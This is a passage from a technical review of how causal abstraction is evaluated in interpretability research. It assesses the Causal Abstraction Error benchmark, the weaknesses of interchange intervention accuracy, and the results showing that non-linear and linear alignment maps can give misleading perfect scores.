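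The rule matters for the xor example. If U2 is a real property, such as the gene, changing X would certainly have flipped Y. If U2 is only a device for making the model deterministic, and X is the only real cause of Y, then Y's values under X = 0 and X = 1 are two independent fair coin flips, so changing X would have flipped Y with probability 1/2. The interventional distributions are the same in both cases, but an expected distance can still depend on how the background inputs enter the equations. A modeller who reports one should therefore say whether those inputs correspond to anything real.

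## Which measures separated valid from invalid abstractions in tests?

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations. They made broken versions of each system and checked which measures distinguished these from the valid versions. Measures that compare a system with its high-level explanation under interventions did best. Their new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), was the only one to pass every test.

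### Ten systems and how they were broken

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 diffusing particles | heat equation | diffusion set to zero |
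| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation | diffusion ten times too fast |
| Magnet | simulated atoms with spins | Ising model on a rigid lattice | coupling between spins doubled |
| Transformer | network compiled from a ranking program | the program | ranks reversed |
| Gene network | six cells of a fly embryo | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | map reads the wrong cells |
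| Adder | single wires | arithmetic on 2-bit numbers | internal carry inverted, then corrected downstream |
| Half-adder | transistor voltages | logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or instructions | one bit of a register stuck at 0 |

In four of these systems (the gas, the animals, the magnet and the processor), the low-level simulator outputs the high-level quantities directly, so the abstraction map leaves them unchanged. Most of the high-level models also have only inputs and outputs. Intervening on the causes of pressure, for example, just means running the gas at another volume and temperature. The adder is an exception because its carry lies between input and output.

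Most of the broken versions give wrong outputs on ordinary inputs, so even a measure that doesn't use internal variables has a fair chance of detecting them. The inverted carry is harder to detect because the sums are still correct.

### Results by family

Méloux and colleagues sort the measures into four families. Observational measures compare outputs while only the inputs vary. Functional measures compare how strongly the outputs respond to each input. Information-theoretic measures assess what the internal states encode, and causal measures compare the models under interventions.

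The causal abstraction measures applied most widely and had the highest AUROC, the chance that a random broken abstraction gets a worse score than a random valid one. Among the other widely applicable measures, the information-theoretic scores and several functional ones gave high errors even to valid abstractions. Other measures were usually right when they flagged an abstraction as broken but missed many broken ones. Some measures were excluded early because they apply to few systems. For instance, measures that compare whole trajectories need a system that changes over time.

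Méloux and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1, then classified abstractions by expecting valid ones to score at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. They set these thresholds after seeing the scores, so the resulting error rates may be too low. The thresholds also aren't equally strict for every measure. The rescaled score for R², the share of variance explained, is (1 − R²)/2, so a model that explains only 80% of the variance still passes at 0.10. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the thresholds.

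The results give little evidence about most of the measures in this field. The paper tests KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence as observational measures, which compare outputs when only the inputs change. Their failure in that role isn't evidence against measures that use the same divergences under internal interventions, such as the average KL divergence of Kekić and colleagues. Among the baselines whose implementation the paper describes, IIA is the only established abstraction measure. A few functional measures also had too little computing time. Méloux and colleagues warn that their scores for Sobol indices, which split the variance of the output among the inputs, were computed from too few samples.

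### The Causal Abstraction Error

CAE starts from the usual discrepancy between the two routes and averages it. There are two versions, which differ in where the sampling starts:

top-down: average over j, i and u of D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), j) )

bottom-up: average over i and u of D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

The top-down version draws a high-level intervention j and then a random low-level intervention i that implements it. This is the intervention-distribution error of Beckers and colleagues, with a mean over j instead of the maximum. The bottom-up version draws i directly and maps it to the high level. One could combine the errors with an average, a maximum or a mixture of the two, but all the experiments use the average, which is easier to estimate from a sample.

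If every intervention has some weight, the top-down and bottom-up versions of the error are zero for the same abstractions, but their nonzero values can differ. In the spoiled sum model, where only the pair (1, 3) goes wrong, suppose the tests set only the inputs and any mismatch counts as 1. Top-down sampling picks S = 4 one time in seven and then (1, 3) one time in three, which gives an error of 1/21, or 0.048. Bottom-up sampling picks (1, 3) one time in 16, which gives 0.063. With a threshold of 0.10, the abstraction would pass as valid under either version.

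The paper's scheme draws an intervention by picking how many variables to set, with every number equally likely, then which ones, then their values. Many of these draws cannot reveal an error. In a chain X → M → Y, a mistake in the arrow from M to Y shows up in Y only if the draw sets M and does not set Y, which happens in two draws out of nine.

The other addition is a test of the unmapped variables, which Méloux and colleagues call a faithfulness test. Some of the draws also overwrite these variables with noise, with no matching intervention on the high-level model. Continuous variables receive Gaussian noise, integers change by −1, 0 or 1, and Boolean variables take random values. The high-level model implies that the unmapped variables don't affect the outcome, so the error rises if they do. Méloux and colleagues also run both versions of CAE without this test.

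This test has a precedent in the theory. Setting only an unmapped variable leaves every high-level state possible, so Beckers and Halpern's rule matches it with making no high-level intervention. The worst-case distance therefore includes the same test whenever the modeller allows such interventions. The category-theoretic error leaves it out because its intervention kernel sets only mapped groups of variables.

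An unmapped variable can affect the output without making the high-level model wrong. Suppose x causes w and w causes y, and the high-level model keeps only X → Y. That model can predict every effect of setting x, yet noise in w will disturb y. The two adders contain many wires like this. Méloux and colleagues declare them "internal" and exempt them from the test. This is sensible, but it means that the modeller decides which variables the test covers, and in a large neural network with only a few mapped units, the modeller must decide this for many variables.

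### Six controlled failures

The ten systems mostly contain visible mistakes, so Méloux and colleagues also built six small examples in which the broken version looks right on ordinary inputs. They scored the valid and broken versions 100 times each and counted a failure as detected if a statistical test found a significant difference between the two sets of scores. (This is easier than the usual task, where a researcher has one candidate model and no valid twin to compare it with.)

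| Experiment | A test that reveals the error | CAE | CAE without the unmapped-variable test | IIA, as reported | IIA, by its definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder | disturb the resource | detected | missed | missed | missed |
| 2. XOR backup path | make a and b differ | detected | missed | missed | missed |
| 3. Wrong intermediate variable | set m to 4 | detected | detected | missed | missed |
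| 4. Spurious mediator | set m | detected | detected | detected | detected |
| 5. Unreachable states | set M to 1 | detected | detected | detected | missed |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | set m | detected | detected | missed | detected |

**Hidden confounder.** The high-level model predicts the final numbers of predators and prey from the initial ones. The low-level model has an extra, unmapped resource r, which multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr. γ is 0 in the valid version and nonzero in the broken one. But r stays at 0 unless someone changes it, so the high-level model still predicts the right populations in any test that sets only mapped variables. CAE scores near 1 with the unmapped-variable test and near 0 without it.

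**XOR backup path.** The high-level model is a chain in which M copies X and Y copies M. The broken low-level model computes y as "m OR (a XOR b)", where a and b are unmapped and normally both 0. The backup path, a XOR b, is active only when a and b differ, so setting both to 1 causes no error. Setting them to independent random bits makes them differ half the time, and y is then wrong if m is 0. Swaps between inputs never change a or b, so IIA does not detect the error.

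CAE detects a wrong intermediate variable in the following example, but IIA does not. The low-level model has m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the broken high-level model has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so z is 2x + 3 in both. Setting m to 4 in both models gives z = 7 in the low-level model and 5.67 in the high-level model, and CAE measures this difference. An interchange intervention instead sets m in each model to the value that model computes from a source input. With a source of x = 2, m is 4 in the low-level model and 6 in the high-level model, but z is 7 in both, so IIA is 100%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also criticises IIA for comparing only outputs.

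It is debatable whether IIA is wrong here. The "broken" model has the right structure and differs only in the units of m, so it would be exact if the abstraction map multiplied m by 1.5. CAE counts the difference as an error because it takes the map as given. In a neural network, where nobody knows in advance which activation stands for which value, a researcher may want to ignore the units. Similarly, the adder with the inverted carry would be exact if the map swapped 0 and 1 for the carry.

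In the spurious mediator test, x causes both m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 in the low-level model. The broken high-level model says that m causes y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. The two models agree on ordinary inputs. But when x = 1, setting m to 7 leaves y at 5 in the low-level model and raises it to 11 in the high-level one. Since the input x = 3 produces m = 7, swapping in the value of m from that input is enough to reveal the error.

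In the unreachable-states case, M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but inputs produce only 0 and 2. The low-level model outputs 1 when M is at least 2, and the broken high-level model outputs 1 when M is at least 1, so the two differ only at M = 1. CAE draws M from the whole range, so a quarter of the draws that set M set it to 1. The unmapped-variable test slows detection here because the noise sometimes pushes M into the same region in the valid version too, which raises that version's score.

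Whether the model in this example is a valid abstraction again depends on the definition used. Lorenz and Tull define an interchange abstraction and show that it amounts to a constructive abstraction restricted to the states that interchange interventions can produce. The broken model meets this weaker standard.

The **wrong causal direction** experiment swaps the two models from experiment 4. The low-level model is the chain, and in the high-level model x causes y directly. Despite the name, no arrow points the wrong way. Setting m to 7 with x at 1 now gives 11 at the low level and 5 at the high level.

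The reported IIA results for experiments 5 and 6 are hard to explain. Experiments 4 and 6 involve the same two sets of equations, so a swap that reveals the error in one must also reveal it in the other. In experiment 5, swaps can only insert 0 or 2, and the models agree on those values. Yet Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detected the error in experiment 5 and missed the one in experiment 6, without explaining why. Exchanging the two results would resolve both problems, so they may have been mislabeled. A source run in which M was set to 1 could explain the result for experiment 5, but not the one for experiment 6.

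They exclude IIA from their further tests because it missed experiments 3 and 6, so it matters whether IIA does catch experiment 6. If it does, the remaining objections are that it misses experiment 3, where the error is in the units, and that it does not cover unmapped variables or unreachable states.

The category-theoretic error was not among the described baselines. Its definition implies that, in discrete versions of these examples, it would miss experiments 1 and 2, where nothing disturbs the unmapped variables, and detect the other four. The worst-case distance would detect all six if the modeller allowed every intervention with a counterpart.

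### How many interventions does it take?

Méloux and colleagues state in their ICML abstract that CAE converges with as few as 30 sampled interventions. In most of their systems, 30 were enough to distinguish the valid version from the broken one almost every time. The gas system needed more because its simulated pressures vary a lot from run to run. In the gene network with added noise, the top-down version needed 25 to 30 interventions and the bottom-up version needed more.

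Thirty interventions are far too few to pin down the error itself. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a standard bound to scores between 0 and 1. To know the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. With 30 tests and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.25, which is much wider than the gap between 0.10 and 0.15. An ε of 0.025, half that gap, takes about 2,950 tests. The bound assumes the worst about how much scores vary, and Asiaee's better method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in experiments. But even 30 tests without a single mismatch only show, with 95% confidence, that the models disagree on less than about 9.5% of cases.

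Rare errors take more interventions to detect. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence of length ℓ. Their wrong high-level model gives the first token the highest rank instead of the lowest whenever it is the smallest, which happens in one sequence out of ℓ. The number of interventions needed for a 95% detection rate grew in proportion to ℓ as ℓ increased from 2 to 15.

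Finding an error that affects a share p of cases generally takes a number of tests proportional to 1/p. This number doesn't depend on the network's depth or width, though each test takes longer in a larger network.

The paper's estimate of about 2.5ℓ tests for a 95% chance of at least one triggering case is too low for long sequences. The chance in n tests is 1 − (1 − 1/ℓ)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is close to 3ℓ if ℓ is large. The two figures nearly agree at ℓ = 3, but at ℓ = 15 a 95% chance requires 44 tests, and the 38 given by the paper's rule provide only a 93% chance. An error that affects one case in a thousand requires about 3,000 tests.

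Méloux and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling as future work, where a researcher who finds a few failures looks for more like them. A plain average over such a sample would overstate the error. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the adaptive one. If half the draws still come from the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2. Asiaee also provides intervals that, unlike the simple bound above, stay valid when a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops once they look good.

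Even a precise average does not show where a model fails. The ranking error above affects only sequences that start with their smallest token, but a score of 1/ℓ does not show this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes this criticism of IIA. Its method checks which pairs of inputs pass the swap tests and looks for regions of the input space where the abstraction holds completely.

### When the errors add up

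With total variation as the distance, CAE has a sum bound like that of Rischel and Weichwald. For a detailed model A, a middle model B and a simple model C,

CAE(A, C) ≤ CAE(A, B) + CAE(B, C)

The proof is much like theirs, but a bound on averages also requires the three averages to weight the interventions consistently. For the bottom-up version, drawing an intervention on A and mapping it to B must give the same distribution as drawing one on B directly. For the top-down version, drawing from C down to B and then to A must match the distributions used for each pair of levels.

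The sum model shows how the bound can fail. Let A be the model with X1 and X2, let B be the exact model with Y = S, and let C be a copy of B that is wrong only when S is 3. All 16 settings of the pair have equal weight in A, and all seven values of S have equal weight in B. The error from A to B is 0, and the error from B to C is 1/7, or about 0.14. But four of the 16 pairs add up to 3, so the error from A to C is 0.25, which is more than the other two errors combined. The bound fails because equal weights on pairs do not become equal weights on sums. Rischel and Weichwald's measure avoids the problem by taking the error at the worst intervention.

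The bound also depends on the choice of distance. With squared error, which the paper names as an option for deterministic models, the combined error of two steps can exceed the sum of their separate errors. If each step adds 1 to every prediction, each has an error of 1, but the combined error is 4. For KL divergence, Méloux and colleagues offer a looser bound with an additional term, which requires the log ratio of the probabilities in the first step to stay within fixed limits.

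### Does a higher score mean a worse model?

In the simulated gas, CAE mostly rose and fell as expected from physics. Both gas laws had errors near zero at low density and failed almost completely above a density of 0.45 (in the simulation's units). The Van der Waals equation, which accounts for particle size and attraction, kept its error below 0.05 up to a higher density than the ideal gas law did. When the researchers replaced the temperature T in the ideal gas law with a power of T, the error was lowest at the correct power, 1, and rose to about 0.7 at a power of 0.5 and 0.42 at 1.5.

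Small differences are less trustworthy. The paper judges the Van der Waals equation slightly better in most conditions at low density, but in its figures that equation does better only when pressure is the predicted variable (0.014 against 0.023 for the ideal gas law). The ideal gas law does better for volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each figure comes from ten samples, so these gaps may be noise.

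### How far to trust the result

The researchers who proposed CAE also chose the systems, broken versions and thresholds used to test it. They acknowledge that these choices are debatable, suggest blind evaluations and systems contributed by others, and have released their code. No independent test of CAE seems to have appeared yet.

Méloux and colleagues claim in their abstract that causal measures succeed only when they test the unmapped variables. The ten main systems provide little evidence for this. According to one appendix, only the adder and the gene network have any unmapped variables, and in the other systems the versions with and without the test differ only by sampling noise. According to another appendix, the adder has none either. In the gene network, the unmapped variables are outputs of the single simulated step, so disturbing them can't affect anything else. Almost all the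 evidence for the test therefore comes from experiments 1 and 2, which Méloux and colleagues designed to require it.

All the high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark never requires matching random contexts between levels. It cannot show how CAE scores models that agree on every interventional distribution but disagree on counterfactuals, like the xor pair.

The nearest independent evidence concerns a related practice. A circuit is a part of a neural network that supposedly produces some behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the signals outside it and check whether the output survives. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits, made by editing circuits that earlier work had identified or that were built into the network. They counted how often the usual score, based on KL divergence, preferred the circuit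 that reproduced the network's answers less well on new prompts. The rate depended heavily on the replacement:

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Naming the indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| A synthetic task with a known mechanism | 1.2% | 1.9% | 70.1% |

The comparison favors the first column, because Geng and colleagues also used signals from other prompts when they judged which circuit was better. They attribute the wrong preferences partly to the unusual inputs that replacement creates for the rest of the circuit. When they restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the preferences reversed.

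CAE's unmapped-variable test also replaces signals, using Gaussian noise for continuous variables. This noise may be nothing like the values the network normally produces, so a high error could mean that the unmapped variables matter in normal operation, or only that the noise pushed the network into a state it never otherwise reaches. Repeating the test with values from real inputs would help distinguish these two explanations.

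## Does a low error show that the abstraction is a good one?

A low error alone does not show that an abstraction is good. The measures described so far assess whether two models agree under a given map. Agreement is easy to achieve if the high-level model predicts almost nothing, or if the researcher may choose almost any map. Both problems arise when researchers search for an abstraction by minimising an error.

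### A model that predicts nothing

A high-level model with only one possible state has a pairwise error of zero. It also scores zero under every other measure that compares high-level states, including the worst-case distance, the category-theoretic error, the average KL divergence and CAE. Its map meets the requirements of Méloux and colleagues, since it is constructive and reaches every high-level state. Only measures that compare low-level outcomes, such as IIL, detect the lost information.

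The sum model shows what we can learn from a second number reported alongside the error. This number, in the last column, is how much information the model's prediction gives about the actual Y when all 16 settings of X1 and X2 are equally likely.

| High-level model | Worst-case error | Information about Y, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum model | 0 | 2.66 |
| Exact, but Y is only "0–3" or "4–7" | 0 | 0.95 |
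| One state | 0 | 0 |
| Y = S, paired with the spoiled low-level model | 3 | 2.66 |

Ranked by error alone, the one-state model beats the last one, which is right in 15 of the 16 settings.

IIA rules out the one-state model because the algorithm has to give the network's answers, but IIA can still be high when an intermediate variable is trivial. Suppose the variable has only one value, and the researcher aligns it with a hidden unit that affects nothing. Swaps then change neither the algorithm's output nor the network's, so IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, which may be 100%.

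### A map that does part of the computation

A detailed high-level model can also get an undeserved perfect score if the map is flexible enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example, a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches. D2 holds the final answer, computed from all four objects in one step, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches.

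Here 1 means "match" or "true" and −1 means the opposite. Let B1 = D1 and B2 = D1 × D2, so that B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In one example, the base has a first pair that matches and a second that does not, so D1 = 1 and D2 = −1, and the source has a first pair that does not match. Replacing D1 with its value from the source has no effect, because the output does not depend on it. Replacing B1 instead gives B1 = −1 and leaves B2 at −1. Converting back gives D2 = B1 × B2 = 1, so the output becomes "true", which is what the two-step algorithm gives. The output agrees with the algorithm for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. But the multiplication that compares the two pairs happens in the map, and the circuit has no such step after D1.

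Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen almost without limit. Their alignment map takes the place of the rotation in DAS and can be any one-to-one recoding of a layer's activations. With no restriction on the recoding, any algorithm for a task fits any network under interchange interventions, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
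- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some activation in each layer leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption sounds strong, but Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers satisfy it with probability one if one ignores rounding.

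The proof constructs the map as a lookup table. The map gives every activation vector that can occur a unique code in each coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the input. A swap produces a combination of codes that no ordinary run produces, such as the source's code in the first coordinate and the base's code in the rest. The map can convert that combination into any activation, so whoever builds the map chooses one that leads to the algorithm's answer. They have to run the algorithm to find that answer.

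The four inputs of the AND networks form 16 ordered pairs of base and source. In four of these pairs, the base and source are the same, so the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged. The map can produce either answer in the other 12, so one network can fit 4,096 different tables of answers. The four identical pairs also explain the last assumption, since no map can correct a wrong answer when an input is swapped with itself. Random samples contain few identical pairs, so a network that can't do the task may still score close to 100%.

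### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues found such scores in practice when they tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Guessing between the two names would be right about half the time.

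With a reversible neural network as the map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although only the two larger models ever learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model learns it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. For a small untrained network on hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

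The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the map. One of Sutter and colleagues' algorithms copies the first object and then computes the answer, and its IIA stayed near 50% even with the flexible map. The map reached over 99% on 1,000 training examples but no more than 55% on 1.28 million. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

The result revives an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that, on naive accounts of computation, a physical system can trivially implement a computation. Geiger and colleagues note that a common reply was that implementation also requires the right causal structure. The theorem suggests that this requirement rules out little if the mapping is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation depends on the mapping, and define it relative to a class of admissible maps. They argue that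 the choice of class should depend on what we want from an explanation, especially prediction and generalisation.

### Comparing with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the problem as one of statistical inference. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, so it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown. The paper argues that an abstraction found by searching is likewise an estimate from limited data, and that researchers should report the uncertainty in IIA and compare it with the IIA of networks that lack the mechanism.

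The recommended test repeats the whole search on B randomised copies of the network. If k of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them matches the real score. The test correctly classes the Pythia result as not significant, because if 20 random networks all reach 100%, p is 1 whatever the trained network scores.

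The paper tries this only on probes, which are classifiers trained to read a label from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing in every layer of BERT. But they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT.

A fully randomised network is a weak baseline, since comparing against it only shows whether training mattered. The paper also suggests randomising one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using partly trained versions of the network, each of which tests something different. None of these comparisons necessarily distinguishes between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. The paper calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one with the lowest error, and warns that a high IIA for one algorithm does not rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one.

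Testing more interventions can help distinguish between abstractions that fit equally well. Suppose A and B both copy X, and the output is "A or B". With no intervention, "the network uses only A", "only B" and "both" predict the output equally well. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 refutes "only B", and setting B to 1 refutes "only A". But if the map between the network and the abstraction is flexible enough, extra interventions need not separate the candidates, because the map can be fitted to those interventions too.

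### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to linear maps, and there is good evidence that it helps. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task with three comparisons, p, q and r, whose answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)". One algorithm computes the two brackets. The other computes q and "p or r", then combines them with "and". They trained some networks to store the intermediate values of the first algorithm and others to store those of the second. These are the approximate IIA scores in the second layer:

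| Network trained to use | Map | IIA, two brackets | IIA, q and "p or r" |
|---|---|---|---|
| two brackets | linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| two brackets | non-linear | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| q and "p or r" | linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| q and "p or r" | non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only linear maps identify the right algorithm. Untrained networks often scored above 0.8 on this task with non-linear maps, so a trained network scoring near 1.00 could pass the random-network test for both algorithms.

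The restriction may also exclude real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, but as of 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model.

Constructive maps are stricter because each high-level variable needs its own group of units. This rules out the circuit above, because B2 depends on D1, which B1 already uses. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exactness only establishes agreement under matching interventions, while a constructive alignment also shows where each high-level variable is located. But trained networks often spread a variable over many shared units, as the hierarchical equality network did. If we allow an arbitrary recoding before requiring a constructive map, the theorem applies again.

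### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linearity does not guarantee that an abstraction with a low error is a good one. Their example is the linguistically implausible claim that an English model uses the gender of the subject to choose between "is" and "are".

Suppose a unit g is 1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones, and has no outgoing connections. Another unit, n, determines the verb, which is "are" if n is above 0. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1. We can recode the two units as z1 = g + n and z2 = g. A masculine base then has z1 = −2 and z2 = −1, and a feminine source has z1 = 0 and z2 = 1. Replacing the base's z1 with the source's gives z1 = 0 and z2 = −1, which converts back to g = −1 and n = 1, so the model outputs "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although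 g has no effect on the model's output.

This works because a linear map can read along one direction, here g + n, and write along another, here n, whereas a rotation has to read and write along the same direction. In this example, a rotation can raise n by at most 1, to exactly 0, so the verb stays the same. If n started at −0.9, a rotation would change the verb too. *Parasite Features* proves a general result of this kind for invertible linear maps and a similar one for rotations under stricter conditions.

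The paper finds the gender effect in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. A more worrying case is the carry variable from the MIB benchmark's addition task. In Llama-3.1 8B, rotations do not align well with this variable, but a slightly larger class of maps, which apply a rotation and then a linear map to two of the coordinates, aligns well on held-out test data. In the resulting plane, one direction separates sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along a perpendicular direction changes the model's answer by 10. Removing the whole plane lowers accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes leaves it at about 99.1%. According to the paper, language models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model does not use this plane.

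The paper understates the difference when it describes its maps as only marginally more expressive than rotations. A swap of one coordinate depends only on the reading and writing directions, and two directions always lie in a plane, so for such swaps the paper's maps can do everything that a general invertible linear map can. Rotations are still restrictive, and they gave the more conservative result for the carry.

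Wu, Geiger and others had answered a narrower version of this objection in 2024, arguing that a genuine representation may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction is not in itself a fault. That seems right, but it means that IIA cannot show whether the model uses the feature in ordinary runs. One has to check this separately, for example by removing the feature.

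### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table can still score well on held-out data if the test inputs share parts with the training inputs. The untrained Pythia models got their perfect scores on held-out sentences that shared names with the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear one did reasonably well.

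So the split should separate anything a map could memorise, such as names, and not just whole sentences. Even then, it detects only memorisation. The rule B2 = D1 × D2 works for every input to the circuit, and the gender map works for every sentence in which g and n take the values above, so each generalises perfectly within its task.

### Charging for complexity

One could also prefer the simplest map that reaches a given score. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the complexity needed for a good fit fell during training. Early on, only the deeper maps fitted well. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached 100%. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task. A curve of IIA against map complexity therefore gives more information than a single score.

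Turning the curve into one number requires a rule for weighing accuracy against complexity, and nobody has a principled one. Researchers who use probes disagreed about the same trade-off. They tried subtracting the accuracy a probe could achieve by memorising, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring how short a description of the labels can be with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved, and recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

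A penalty for complexity would also miss simple but misleading maps. The circuit's map needs one multiplication. To swap one coordinate, the linear maps in *Parasite Features* need about twice as many numbers as a rotation, because they specify two directions instead of one. Any penalty large enough to exclude these maps might also exclude a correct map for a variable that the network actually reads along one direction and writes along another.
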